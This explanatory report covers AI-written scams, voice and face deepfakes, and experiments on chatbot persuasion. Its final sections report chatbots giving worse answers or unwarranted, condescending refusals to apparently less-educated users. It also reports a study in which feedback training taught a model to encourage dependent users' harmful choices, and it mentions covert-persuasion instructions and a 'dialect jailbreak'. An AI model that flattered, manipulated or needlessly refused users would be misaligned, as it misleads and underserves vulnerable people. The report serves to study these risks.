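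Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to place duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Companies that fail in these duties can face large fines and may have to compensate victims, but the law does not guarantee a refund. In June 2026 Britain was still the only country that required refunds for authorised payment fraud, according to Seers of Reuters. British victims with qualifying claims can get a refund without a finding that a company did something wrong, which makes it easier for people who would struggle to pursue a complaint to recover their money. But the companies whose services carried the scam pay nothing towards the refund.

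## Scams written or voiced by AI

AI can help fraudsters find people, write to them and win their trust. It can write fluent messages, copy a voice, and make realistic pictures and videos of people, known as deepfakes. Bank checks and refunds come later, when the victim is about to pay or has already paid. If AI removes the clues that skilled people use to recognise a scam, digital literacy may protect them less than it used to.

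### What AI changes for a fraudster

Fraudsters no longer need to write the victim's language well. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, rehearse roles and answer victims' questions convincingly. Chatbots can also keep many conversations going at once, which helps fraudsters run romance and investment scams where gaining a victim's trust takes weeks.

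AI also makes it cheap to tailor a message to one person. Suppose a personal message takes $2 worth of a fraudster's time and one recipient in 200 pays. The fraudster must take more than $400 from each victim to make a profit. If software writes the message for one cent, the fraudster needs only a little over $2 from each victim. Mass emails were already cheap, but AI makes tailored fraud worthwhile even against people with little money.

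Voice cloning software mainly works by reading typed words aloud in the copied voice or by converting the fraudster's own speech into it. Criminals use cloned voices in "grandparent scams", in which a supposed grandchild calls in distress and needs money at once. They also impersonate people whom the victim knows only by sight. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) mentions a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

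These tools remove several warning signs that people have learned to look for. The UCLA researchers included spelling mistakes among the warning signs they taught, but chatbots rarely make them. Clumsy grammar and impersonal greetings are no longer reliable signs either, and a familiar voice no longer proves who is calling. A reverse image search can expose a dating profile that uses a stolen photograph, but it finds no earlier copy of a newly generated face. The request for money or information remains a warning sign because the fraud cannot work without it.

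### Tests of AI-written emails

Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, has helped run three tests of how many people click on links in AI-written emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that AI-written emails drew far fewer clicks than emails people wrote using an expert set of rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that the two kinds did equally well. Heiding worked with Reuters on the third test, in 2025, which focused on older people.

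| Test | People | Clicked on ordinary spam | Clicked on emails by human experts | Clicked on AI-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| 2024 | 101, recruited around universities | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| 2025 | 108 older volunteers | Not tested | Not tested | About 11% |

AI caught up with the experts partly because the experts' emails did worse in 2024 than in 2023. The people and the emails were different, so the two years are hard to compare. Each group in 2024 had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% could easily be 40% or 70%. The AI also had the advantage of using details about each person from the web, while the experts sent everyone in their group the same email about a research project. This is still a realistic comparison, since a human fraudster rarely has time to research every target.

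For the 2025 test, reporters picked the nine most convincing of several dozen chatbot-written emails, and Heiding sent several to each volunteer. About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked on a link. Five of the nine emails drew clicks.

The test shows little more than that chatbots can write emails that some older people will click on. Reuters and Heiding did not include emails written by people, so the result cannot show that AI made the emails more effective. They also did not include younger people, so it cannot show that older people are easier to fool. They measured clicks rather than losses. A click led to a page explaining the study, and some who clicked might have stopped before giving a real fraudster their card number.

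The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them warier or more willing to click. They came from a large retirement community and a seniors' computer club in California, and the club's members probably have better digital skills than most people their age.

Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from Proofpoint, a security company whose clients send test scam emails to their own employees. Employees fell for 5.8% of those emails. But the 11% is a share of people, each of whom received several emails. The volunteers' rate per email was almost certainly lower, so the two groups may not have differed much.

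The table also does not show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the 2024 emails used personal details, while the older volunteers got general offers, such as a discount programme. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on the discount offer and could not explain why, since he did not need a discount. He had also once given his card details to a real fraudster who claimed he owed a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

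### The first official count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints related to AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It counted 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that, according to AARP, Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2025.

The table shows some of the main types of crime. The FBI's full list adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so even that list leaves out many of the AI-related complaints.

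| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| Fake business emails | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 |
| Romance and distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,200 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

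Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or company bosses appear to recommend an investment. Distress scams, which include calls in a grandchild's cloned voice, cost victims a little over $5 million, or less than 1% of the total. Many families may be too ashamed to report such a call, but actual losses would have to be over a hundred times the reported amount to match those from investment fraud.

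The FBI gives figures on AI-related complaints for only two age groups. People aged 60 and over made 3,143 complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 each. Those aged 17 and under made 355 complaints and lost about $360 each. The older group made 14% of all AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. Its share of losses to all internet crime is similar, at 37%, so these figures give little reason to think that AI has shifted fraud towards older people. The age-group figures exclude complainants who chose not to give their age.

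The FBI's count of AI-related complaints is a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI. It includes any complaint that mentions AI, even if the fraudster only claimed to have an AI program that picks shares. It leaves out every victim who did not suspect that AI was involved, and most have no way to find out. An email looks the same whether a chatbot or a person wrote it, and a phone call usually leaves no recording to examine.

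Many victims of investment fraud very likely don't realize that the scammers used AI. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI bases this claim on its loss figures, in which AI-related complaints account for only $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. Those figures don't establish the claim, since some of the other losses may have involved no AI.

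Mentioning AI in a complaint also takes some AI literacy. *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. The FBI's count may therefore miss more AI-related fraud among older people than among younger ones.

### Who can recognise a fake voice or face

Müller and Choong used an online game with 1,768 players to test how well people recognise fake voices. Players heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or fake; half the clips were fake. They were right about 71% of the fake clips and 64% of the real ones. Fake voices from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, and players were right about 61% of them.

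In a similar game in 2021, players accepted 73% of real clips and 27% of fake ones as real, a gap of 46 percentage points. By 2026 they accepted 64% and 29%, a gap of 35 points. By this gap, the usual measure of discernment, players got worse at telling real speech from fake. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at spotting fakes but have become more suspicious of real speech. The most likely explanation is that fakes improved and would have fooled more players if the players had not become more suspicious. The two games used different recordings, which could also explain part of the change.

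Digital skill helped only a little. Players who rated themselves as IT experts were typically right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for everyone else. Complete beginners did as well as people just below expert level. Practice helped about as much. Players saw the right answer after each clip and improved by about four percentage points, but stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

Earlier studies also found little benefit from technical skill. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which people who felt comfortable with IT were no better at detecting deepfakes, whether or not they worked in the field. In another, though, people who spent more time on social media were better at recognising fake videos. In several studies of fake faces, people did no better than chance.

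The evidence on age is mixed. Age made no clear difference in the voice game, but the published comparison covers ages only up to 49. Older players did worse in the 2021 game. According to Washburn and colleagues, studies of fake videos show no consistent relationship with age, though some included few older people.

Older people do seem easier to fool with computer-generated faces. Washburn and colleagues showed real and generated faces to 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 people aged 60 to 89. Both groups rated the generated faces as more real than the photographs, and the difference was larger among the older people. Lack of schooling can't explain this, because the older group averaged almost two more years of education. Older people may be more easily fooled because they rely more on familiarity, and software tends to generate average-looking faces, which feel familiar. The researchers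 had removed generated faces with obvious faults, and everyone saw each face for only three seconds before rating it.

All these tests probably overstate how well people spot fakes in daily life. The participants knew that some of the items were fake and only had to judge them, whereas a grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson crying on the phone has no such warning.

### Younger people, migrants and confidence

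Older people are not always the most susceptible. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, showed 78 people eight text conversations, half of them scams. Without help, people recognised at least 94% of the scams involving romance, investments or someone posing as an authority, but only 64% recognised a fake job offer that asked for a fee. People under 25 were about 22 percentage points less likely to recognise it than those aged 25 to 44. This may reflect inexperience with how employers hire more than a lack of digital skill. The age difference fits the American complaints data, in which younger adults more often report losing money to fake jobs.

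Some participants also saw a warning tool that scored how likely the conversation was to be a scam and predicted what a scammer would write next. A close match between the prediction and the next real message was a reason for suspicion. People with the tool recognised 97% of the scams, compared with 88% without it, and also did slightly better on the genuine conversations. The tool therefore made them better at telling the two apart, unlike the UCLA lessons, which only made people more cautious.

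Under-25s with the tool did better on the job scam than those without it, but were much less likely than older participants to call it helpful. Tan and colleagues suggest that they were overconfident and credited themselves. If so, the people who most need such a warning may switch it off. But this evidence comes from one job scam and a few dozen people who saw the tool. The tool was also a mock-up. The researchers wrote its predictions and scores knowing which conversations were scams, so a real one would help less.

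Migrants might be especially exposed to AI impersonation because they often send money to relatives abroad whom they cannot easily visit. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) surveyed 31 professionals, nearly all Nigerian and most living in Britain or the United States. Almost a quarter said they had been targeted in the past year by a scam involving somebody they knew back home. Oluwasanya concludes that confidence in recognising AI content and a habit of checking messages protect people.

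The survey cannot support that conclusion. Oluwasanya calculated each person's vulnerability from four answers: how worried they were about scams, whether a scammer had targeted them, how confident they were about recognising AI, and how carefully they checked messages. The analysis found that three of these answers predicted vulnerability, but they were bound to because the vulnerability score was calculated from them. No respondent took a test of whether they could recognise AI content or reported whether they had lost money. All the respondents had degrees, so the survey provides no evidence about migrants with little education.

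Confidence in one's ability to spot fakes is a particularly doubtful protection. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite studies in which people overestimated their ability to recognise fake faces, and the UCLA lessons made people more confident but no better at judging. Checking messages is more promising because it can work even for people who can't tell real from fake.

### Checks that work even if the fake is perfect

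The simplest check is to hang up and call the person back on a number you already have. This works however good the cloned voice is, because the fraudster normally doesn't control the real person's phone. A criminal can get around this with a SIM swap, which involves getting the phone company to transfer someone's number to another phone, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025. Calling back takes hardly any digital skill and works from a landline.

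Families can also agree on a password that a caller must give before anyone sends money. Asking a question that only a relative should be able to answer works similarly, but a fraudster may find the answer on social media.

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, discussed these checks with 37 people aged 70 to 94 living in a retirement facility in the northeastern United States. Many already called relatives to confirm suspicious messages, and many had agreed on a password. One woman had received a call from someone claiming to be her grandson. When she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, the caller hung up.

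The participants also saw problems. Calling back fails if nobody answers, and a fraudster who claims to be in jail or hospital has already explained why the real grandson might not pick up. Some people ignored all calls from unknown numbers, often on a younger relative's advice, but had missed urgent medical messages as a result. Participants thought passwords and family questions gave strong protection. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that these help only if the person suspects something and remembers to ask. Making the check a fixed rule for every request for money would partly solve this, because people would do it even when they suspected nothing.

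No trial has shown how often people use these checks during a real call. People with dementia may forget the password or the rule, and in Chicago most of those who spoke to the fictitious agency went along with it. People without close family have nobody to agree a password with. The focus group participants had relatives who helped them, so they may have been more positive about these checks than isolated people would be.

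These checks also do little against investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI-related losses. The fraudster is usually a stranger, so the victim has no known number to call. The victim could look the firm up on a financial regulator's website or ask someone who has nothing to gain, but that takes more skill and more suspicion than calling a relative.

Software could take over some of the checking. In the voice game, a detection program was right 94.5% of the time, but most real-world calls are genuine. If one call in 1,000 were fake and the program had the same error rate on genuine and fake calls, it would raise about 58 false alarms for every fake it caught. Such programs also tend to do worse on voices from new generators. Software may do better with emails. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study, a chatbot caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the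 test included only 18 genuine emails.

Someone else can also notice the fraud and tell the victim. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and contacts them. The FBI estimates that this saved victims $226 million in 2025, or about $60,000 per person contacted. The estimate depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid. But most of these people had not recognised the fraud themselves, so a warning that relied on their own suspicion would probably have come too late.

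## Experiments on who chatbots persuade

Fraudsters use AI to write and speak for them, but a chatbot can also argue a case on its own. Researchers can study this closely because they choose the chatbot's goal and who talks to it. Their experiments clearly show that chatbots are persuasive, but it is much less clear whom they persuade most. Most of the experiments also measure persuasion rather than deception, and someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has not been deceived.

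### How persuasive chatbots are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with a chatbot or another person, mostly about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, chatbots shifted these ratings by about 13 points, champion debaters by about eight, professional canvassers by seven and ordinary people by five. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by seven.

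The chatbots seem to have won by saying more. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, and made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, so participants seem to have been poor at telling true claims from false ones in these conversations.

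Five to ten months later, the shift in attitudes had shrunk from 13 points to 2, and there was no detectable effect on donations.

Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss a topic, which people rarely do with a chatbot in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more ordinary situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paying 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot for several weeks. For some, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

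Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale, the covert arguments had a detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added suggestions for conversations about the economy. Those who did usually saw only a sentence or two about it, and people who saw the arguments more often were not more persuaded.

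This is reassuring about a company that secretly adjusts a popular assistant, though a company could try harder than the researchers did. It is less reassuring about fraud, because a fraudster's chatbot starts the conversation and keeps it on money, while an assistant has to wait for the user to raise a relevant topic.

### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first gave an opinion, such as how to divide 1,000 dollars between a safe fund and a risky one. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. In one version, the researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals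 to fear or guilt. In the other, they named no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone.

Participants then gave their opinion again and made a small decision about money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could stake a bonus on the investments they had chosen, and in the health experiments, they could give up a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

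The results are given as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it did not happen to, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In finance, 327 people switched to the fund that the manipulative chatbot favoured and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Among those who read cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.4, although the share who switched was less than twice as high with the chatbot (65%) as with the cards (35%).

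The table compares the cards with the chatbot that had instructions to manipulate. The columns on switching cover only people who began on the other side.

| Subject | Switched sides: cards, chatbot | Odds ratio | Committed money: cards, chatbot | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35%, 65% | 3.4 | 52%, 62% | 1.5 |
| Public policy | 31%, 49% | 2.1 | 12%, 15% | 1.3 |
| Health | 46%, 55% | 1.4 | 10%, 11% | 1.2 |

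Finance was the only topic where the chatbot clearly affected what people did with their money. The extra people who invested had not necessarily made a mistake, because the bonus could double, stay the same or halve. Part of the difference between topics also comes from the health cards, which looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, so the chatbot had less room to persuade people further.

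In the policy experiments, the chatbot used manipulative techniques in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% without that instruction, but it changed opinions and actions about equally often either way. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change people's minds. Teaching people to spot emotional tricks might therefore give them little protection, since the chatbot could persuade people without them.

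### Why the difference between countries is not a literacy effect

India differed from Britain and the United States more often than those two differed from each other. Akbulut and colleagues compared each pair of countries on four outcomes in three subject areas. They found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons involving India, but in only five of the 12 between Britain and the United States.

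The differences between Indian participants and the others only partly fit the idea that Indians are more susceptible because more of them are new to the internet. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become surer of an opinion they already held. They were more likely to commit money and to agree to a smaller step, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser.

The comparisons also combined everyone in each country, including people who had only read cards. They show that Indians behaved differently in the experiment, but not that the chatbot affected them differently. The result would look the same if Indians gave more readily to campaign groups regardless of what they had read or heard.

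The tasks differed too. Indians considered farm subsidies and a national minimum wage, while Britons considered private school taxes and high-speed rail. The policy bonus was £3 in Britain and ₹180 (about $2) in India. Countries also differ in their trust in institutions and their habits of giving. All the participants came from websites for paid online tasks, so the Indian participants were probably more used to computers than most Indians.

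A fairer test would compare more and less literate people within each country. The researchers collected some of the data for this. After the experiment, participants rated their agreement with statements about AI, such as that they were good at using it for everyday work. Those in the finance experiments also answered three standard financial literacy questions. But the paper does not report whether either set of answers predicted who changed their mind. The AI questions would be the weaker test, because participants were rating their own ability.

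### Education, age and knowledge

Education did matter in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026). The study showed more than 200 people answers from an AI system, each with an explanation. Some answers were correct, while others were wrong and came with an explanation designed to make people believe them. For example, a financial assistant might recommend an unsuitable investment and support it with statistics.

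Participants trusted the wrong answers nearly as much as the correct ones. The most effective explanations sounded as if an expert had written them, with a neutral tone and citations or figures. People with less formal education, younger people and those who already trusted AI were among the most susceptible. More educated and older participants relied more on what they already knew.

This experiment comes closer to deception than most, because the answers were wrong and came with explanations written to hide the errors. But it offers only limited support for the literacy explanation. The problem was worst on harder questions and in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business, so educated people may have done better because they knew more about the subject rather than because they were better at judging AI. With about 200 participants, each educational group must also have been fairly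 small. The age result goes against the usual picture of older users as more vulnerable. If younger people trust AI more, that could be part of the reason.

Knowledge of the issue also seems to matter in the large persuasion experiments. Of the 14 traits Hackenburg and colleagues tested, only the person's prior opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly changed the chatbots' lead over human persuaders. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. None of the demographic traits made a clear difference.

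The chatbots may still have persuaded some groups more than others. The experiment compared chatbots with people, so if older participants were easier for both to persuade, the chatbots' lead could be the same for older and younger participants. The experiment shows that AI's advantage over human persuaders is widespread, but not who is most persuadable.

In the eight-week experiment, covert arguments had a larger effect on people who had used the chatbot most before the arguments began. The effect was also nearly three times as large among people who trusted the chatbot as among those who did not, but it was tiny in both groups and the difference could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues do not discuss differences by age or education, which would be hard to detect with an overall effect so close to zero.

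### The puzzle about AI literacy

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, although most people expect the opposite. The pattern appeared in data from several countries and in six further studies. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical, and this explained their enthusiasm. They did not think it was more capable or more ethical. ARF's *Lower AI literacy predicts greater receptivity to AI this study finds*, a summary for advertising researchers, notes that literacy here means objective knowledge and receptivity means interest in having AI do a task.

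A British experiment seems to point the other way. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve setting money aside for the project's risks, as experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the money now rejected it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

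People who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to side with the assistant, and they gave its arguments more weight in their decision. Yet they thought the assistant was less competent than other participants did, and their confidence in the experts fell no more than other participants' did.

One possible explanation is overconfidence. The literacy score came from people rating their own familiarity with seven AI-related items, much as Hargittai's questionnaire asks about internet terms. Someone who feels familiar with AI may believe they can tell when it is right, and so accept an argument they would otherwise have questioned. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with higher AI literacy misjudged how well they were performing with AI. They also suggest that literate users may have followed the advice strategically, without thinking highly of its source,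 but they tested neither explanation.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different measures of literacy and different behaviour, namely wanting AI to plan a holiday and siding with it against a panel of experts. The flood-barrier experiment had no right answer, since the researchers invented both sets of opinions, so a participant who changed sides had not necessarily made an error. The experiment therefore cannot show that people who feel literate are easier to deceive.

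If Tully and colleagues are right, though, low AI literacy could expose people to more bad advice from chatbots, even if it did not make them more likely to believe any given piece of advice. This depends on how much they use chatbots, and people who are interested in having AI do something do not always use it.

A better test would measure people's knowledge of AI with questions that have right answers, ask them separately to rate their own knowledge, and then give them both sound and unsound advice. If overconfidence is the problem, people whose self-rating exceeds their test score should accept more of the unsound advice.

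### A 15-minute lesson in how chatbots learn

Researchers can also test whether AI literacy protects people by teaching it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, an online exercise where people act as a language model in training. They first choose the most likely next word in a sentence, then imitate model answers, and finally pick which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Along the way, they see how a model can pick up stereotypes and learn to use emotional appeals. The exercise takes about 15 minutes.

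The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to either the exercise or a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured".

The exercise lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Among people who had watched the video, 32% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause, and a 42% cut in the odds would bring that down to about 22%. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anything from 4% to 65%. Participants knew that nobody would take real money from them. They also met the chatbot straight after the exercise, so the result does not show how long any protection would last.

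People who did the exercise rated their AI literacy at 55 points out of 70, compared with 51 for people who watched the video. But these ratings did not predict who was persuaded, so they could not explain why the exercise worked. The exercise may have taught people something useful that the questions didn't measure, or made them more alert to persuasion without improving their understanding of AI. Education and self-rated expertise in AI before the experiment did not predict who was persuaded either.

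The exercise made the charity chatbot and the hotel assistant less persuasive, as well as the chatbot with no cause. Short lessons on scam emails produced a similar general caution. The researchers see some signs of discernment because, among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the exercise offered more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. This is weak evidence because it compares only the people who were persuaded, and the money was imaginary.

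### People the experiments miss

Nearly all these experiments recruited people online, and very few participants can have had weak digital skills. They usually had to find the study, register, and type messages to a stranger or a chatbot. In the flood-barrier experiment, 183 of the 407 participants used chatbots every day and only seven had never used one. Older people on websites for paid online tasks are also likely to be unusually skilled with technology for their age, as they are on Mechanical Turk.

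Velez and colleagues avoided such websites by emailing registered voters, so they could check which groups were underrepresented. They invited almost five million people, and about one in 1,600 took part. People aged 65 and over were 29% of registered voters but 20% of participants. In Florida, where voter records include race, Black people were 12% of voters and 6% of participants. The records do not cover education or digital skill, so the size of any gap on those is unknown, but the sample excluded anyone who could not manage an email invitation and a new chatbot.

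This makes it hard to interpret the missing or inconsistent links with literacy. Small differences among skilled users may not matter, even if the gap between skilled and first-time users matters a great deal.

The people left out could be easier to persuade than those who took part, particularly if they know less about the subject. But they could also be harder to persuade in these experiments, because the chatbots relied on long written replies full of claims, and a weak reader would take in fewer of those claims. A spoken conversation would remove that obstacle. To find out how easily these people are persuaded, researchers would have to send interviewers with phones to people's homes, as Badrinathan did in Bihar, and include people who have never used a chatbot.

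## Chatbots that mislead their less educated or more dependent users

A chatbot can mislead people even when nobody wants it to, unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, which were instructed to change people's minds, or those that criminals use in scams. It may give worse answers to users who seem less educated, or learn in training to tell some users that their bad ideas are good because they like hearing it. People with weak digital skills could then get worse information than others and find it harder to check.

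### Worse answers for some users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether the quality of a chatbot's answer depends on who seems to be asking. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 about common misconceptions. The researchers presented each question either on its own or after a few sentences in which an invented user introduced themselves. One user was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another was Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who had little schooling and liked fishing. Other introductions varied how well the user knew English and which country they came from.

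In one experiment, the descriptions in each pair had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, and differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Model and questions | No description | American, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
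| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Only Claude clearly did worse for less educated users, and its drop was small for the American user but very large for the Iranian one. GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse on science whenever it was given a description of the user, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so education can't fully explain its drop. In another experiment with different descriptions, GPT-4 lost two to three percentage points on science for less educated users from all three countries tested. MIT News' *Study*, a summary from the researchers' university, overstates the results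 when it reports significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions, because GPT-4's drop on science in the main experiment was not statistically significant.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which leave a user uninformed rather than misinformed. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it had no description of the user. It refused only 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans, so a lack of schooling alone did not cause the increase. When a Russian villager asked which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude declined and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

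Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to educated users. If that share also holds for less educated foreign users alone, about one in 20 of their questions got such a reply. One reply to a biology question mentioned "mighty big scientific words" and said that country folk like "us" didn't study biology much.

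Claude was speaking as the user when it said "us," so a simpler explanation for some of the replies may be that it took the description as a character to play. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may instead discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. They also suggest that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

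The experiment's user descriptions were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a question. But many chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations, so a model may have similar information without the user writing a description. The experiment also involved no real users, so it didn't test whether the people who would get worse answers would notice the errors.

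### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Several tests of newer models vary something related, though.

Refusals have probably become rarer. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, mostly in Swahili and Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The questions did not describe the user, so the results cannot show whether the gap between users has closed.

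Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who stated their identity with users whose dialect implied it. They asked two small models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. One model, Qwen, never refused. The other, Gemma, failed to complete about 28% of the sentences when the user said he was a Black man, about 5% when the instruction was in African American English, and about 4% when it was in standard English with no stated identity. Haq and Saldías call the lower rate for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", but the comparison with standard English suggests that stating an identity raised the failure rate. Nearly all of the 1,743 failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. If chatbots react mainly to stated identities, Poole-Dayan's experiment overstates the problem for ordinary users, who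 rarely state one.

How well people write still affects the quality of the answers they get. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 models requests for help with writing, which they had translated from Chinese into better and worse English. They rated the English on four-step scales for features such as spelling and punctuation. Each one-step improvement raised the answer's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, compared with about 0.21 for making a model ten times larger. Not all of this is unfair treatment, since one scale measured how fully the user had developed their ideas, and a vague request gives any helper less to work with. But people who turn to a chatbot because they write poorly still get less help from it.

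A chatbot's accuracy can depend on the user's language. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on facts about different countries. On average, accuracy was lower in Yorùbá, a major Nigerian language, than in English, by 22 to 24 percentage points on British and American facts and by nine points on Nigerian facts. The average includes two small models adapted to Nigerian languages, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest models. A Yorùbá speaker with poor English could be good at judging sources and still get more wrong answers than an English speaker.

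### A model that learns whom to please

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Many ratings come from paid workers, but ordinary users give a thumbs-up for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on ordinary users' approval. They used simulated users because testing on real people could hurt them.

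In the main experiment, a small Llama model acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted to gamble, smoke, steal or do something else harmful. Short profiles hinted that some users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that others made their own decisions. A second language model played the user and rated the reply from one to ten. The gullible or dependent users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged what they wanted to do, while the independent users preferred sound advice.

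The training had four steps:

1. The model talks to many simulated users. It starts out giving almost entirely sound advice, but its replies vary a little, and some are slightly more permissive than others.
2. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely. Permissive replies to dependent users are often in the first group, and permissive replies to independent users are often in the second.
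4. The new model talks to more users. It is now a little more permissive with dependent people, so some of its replies go further than before, and those get the highest ratings.

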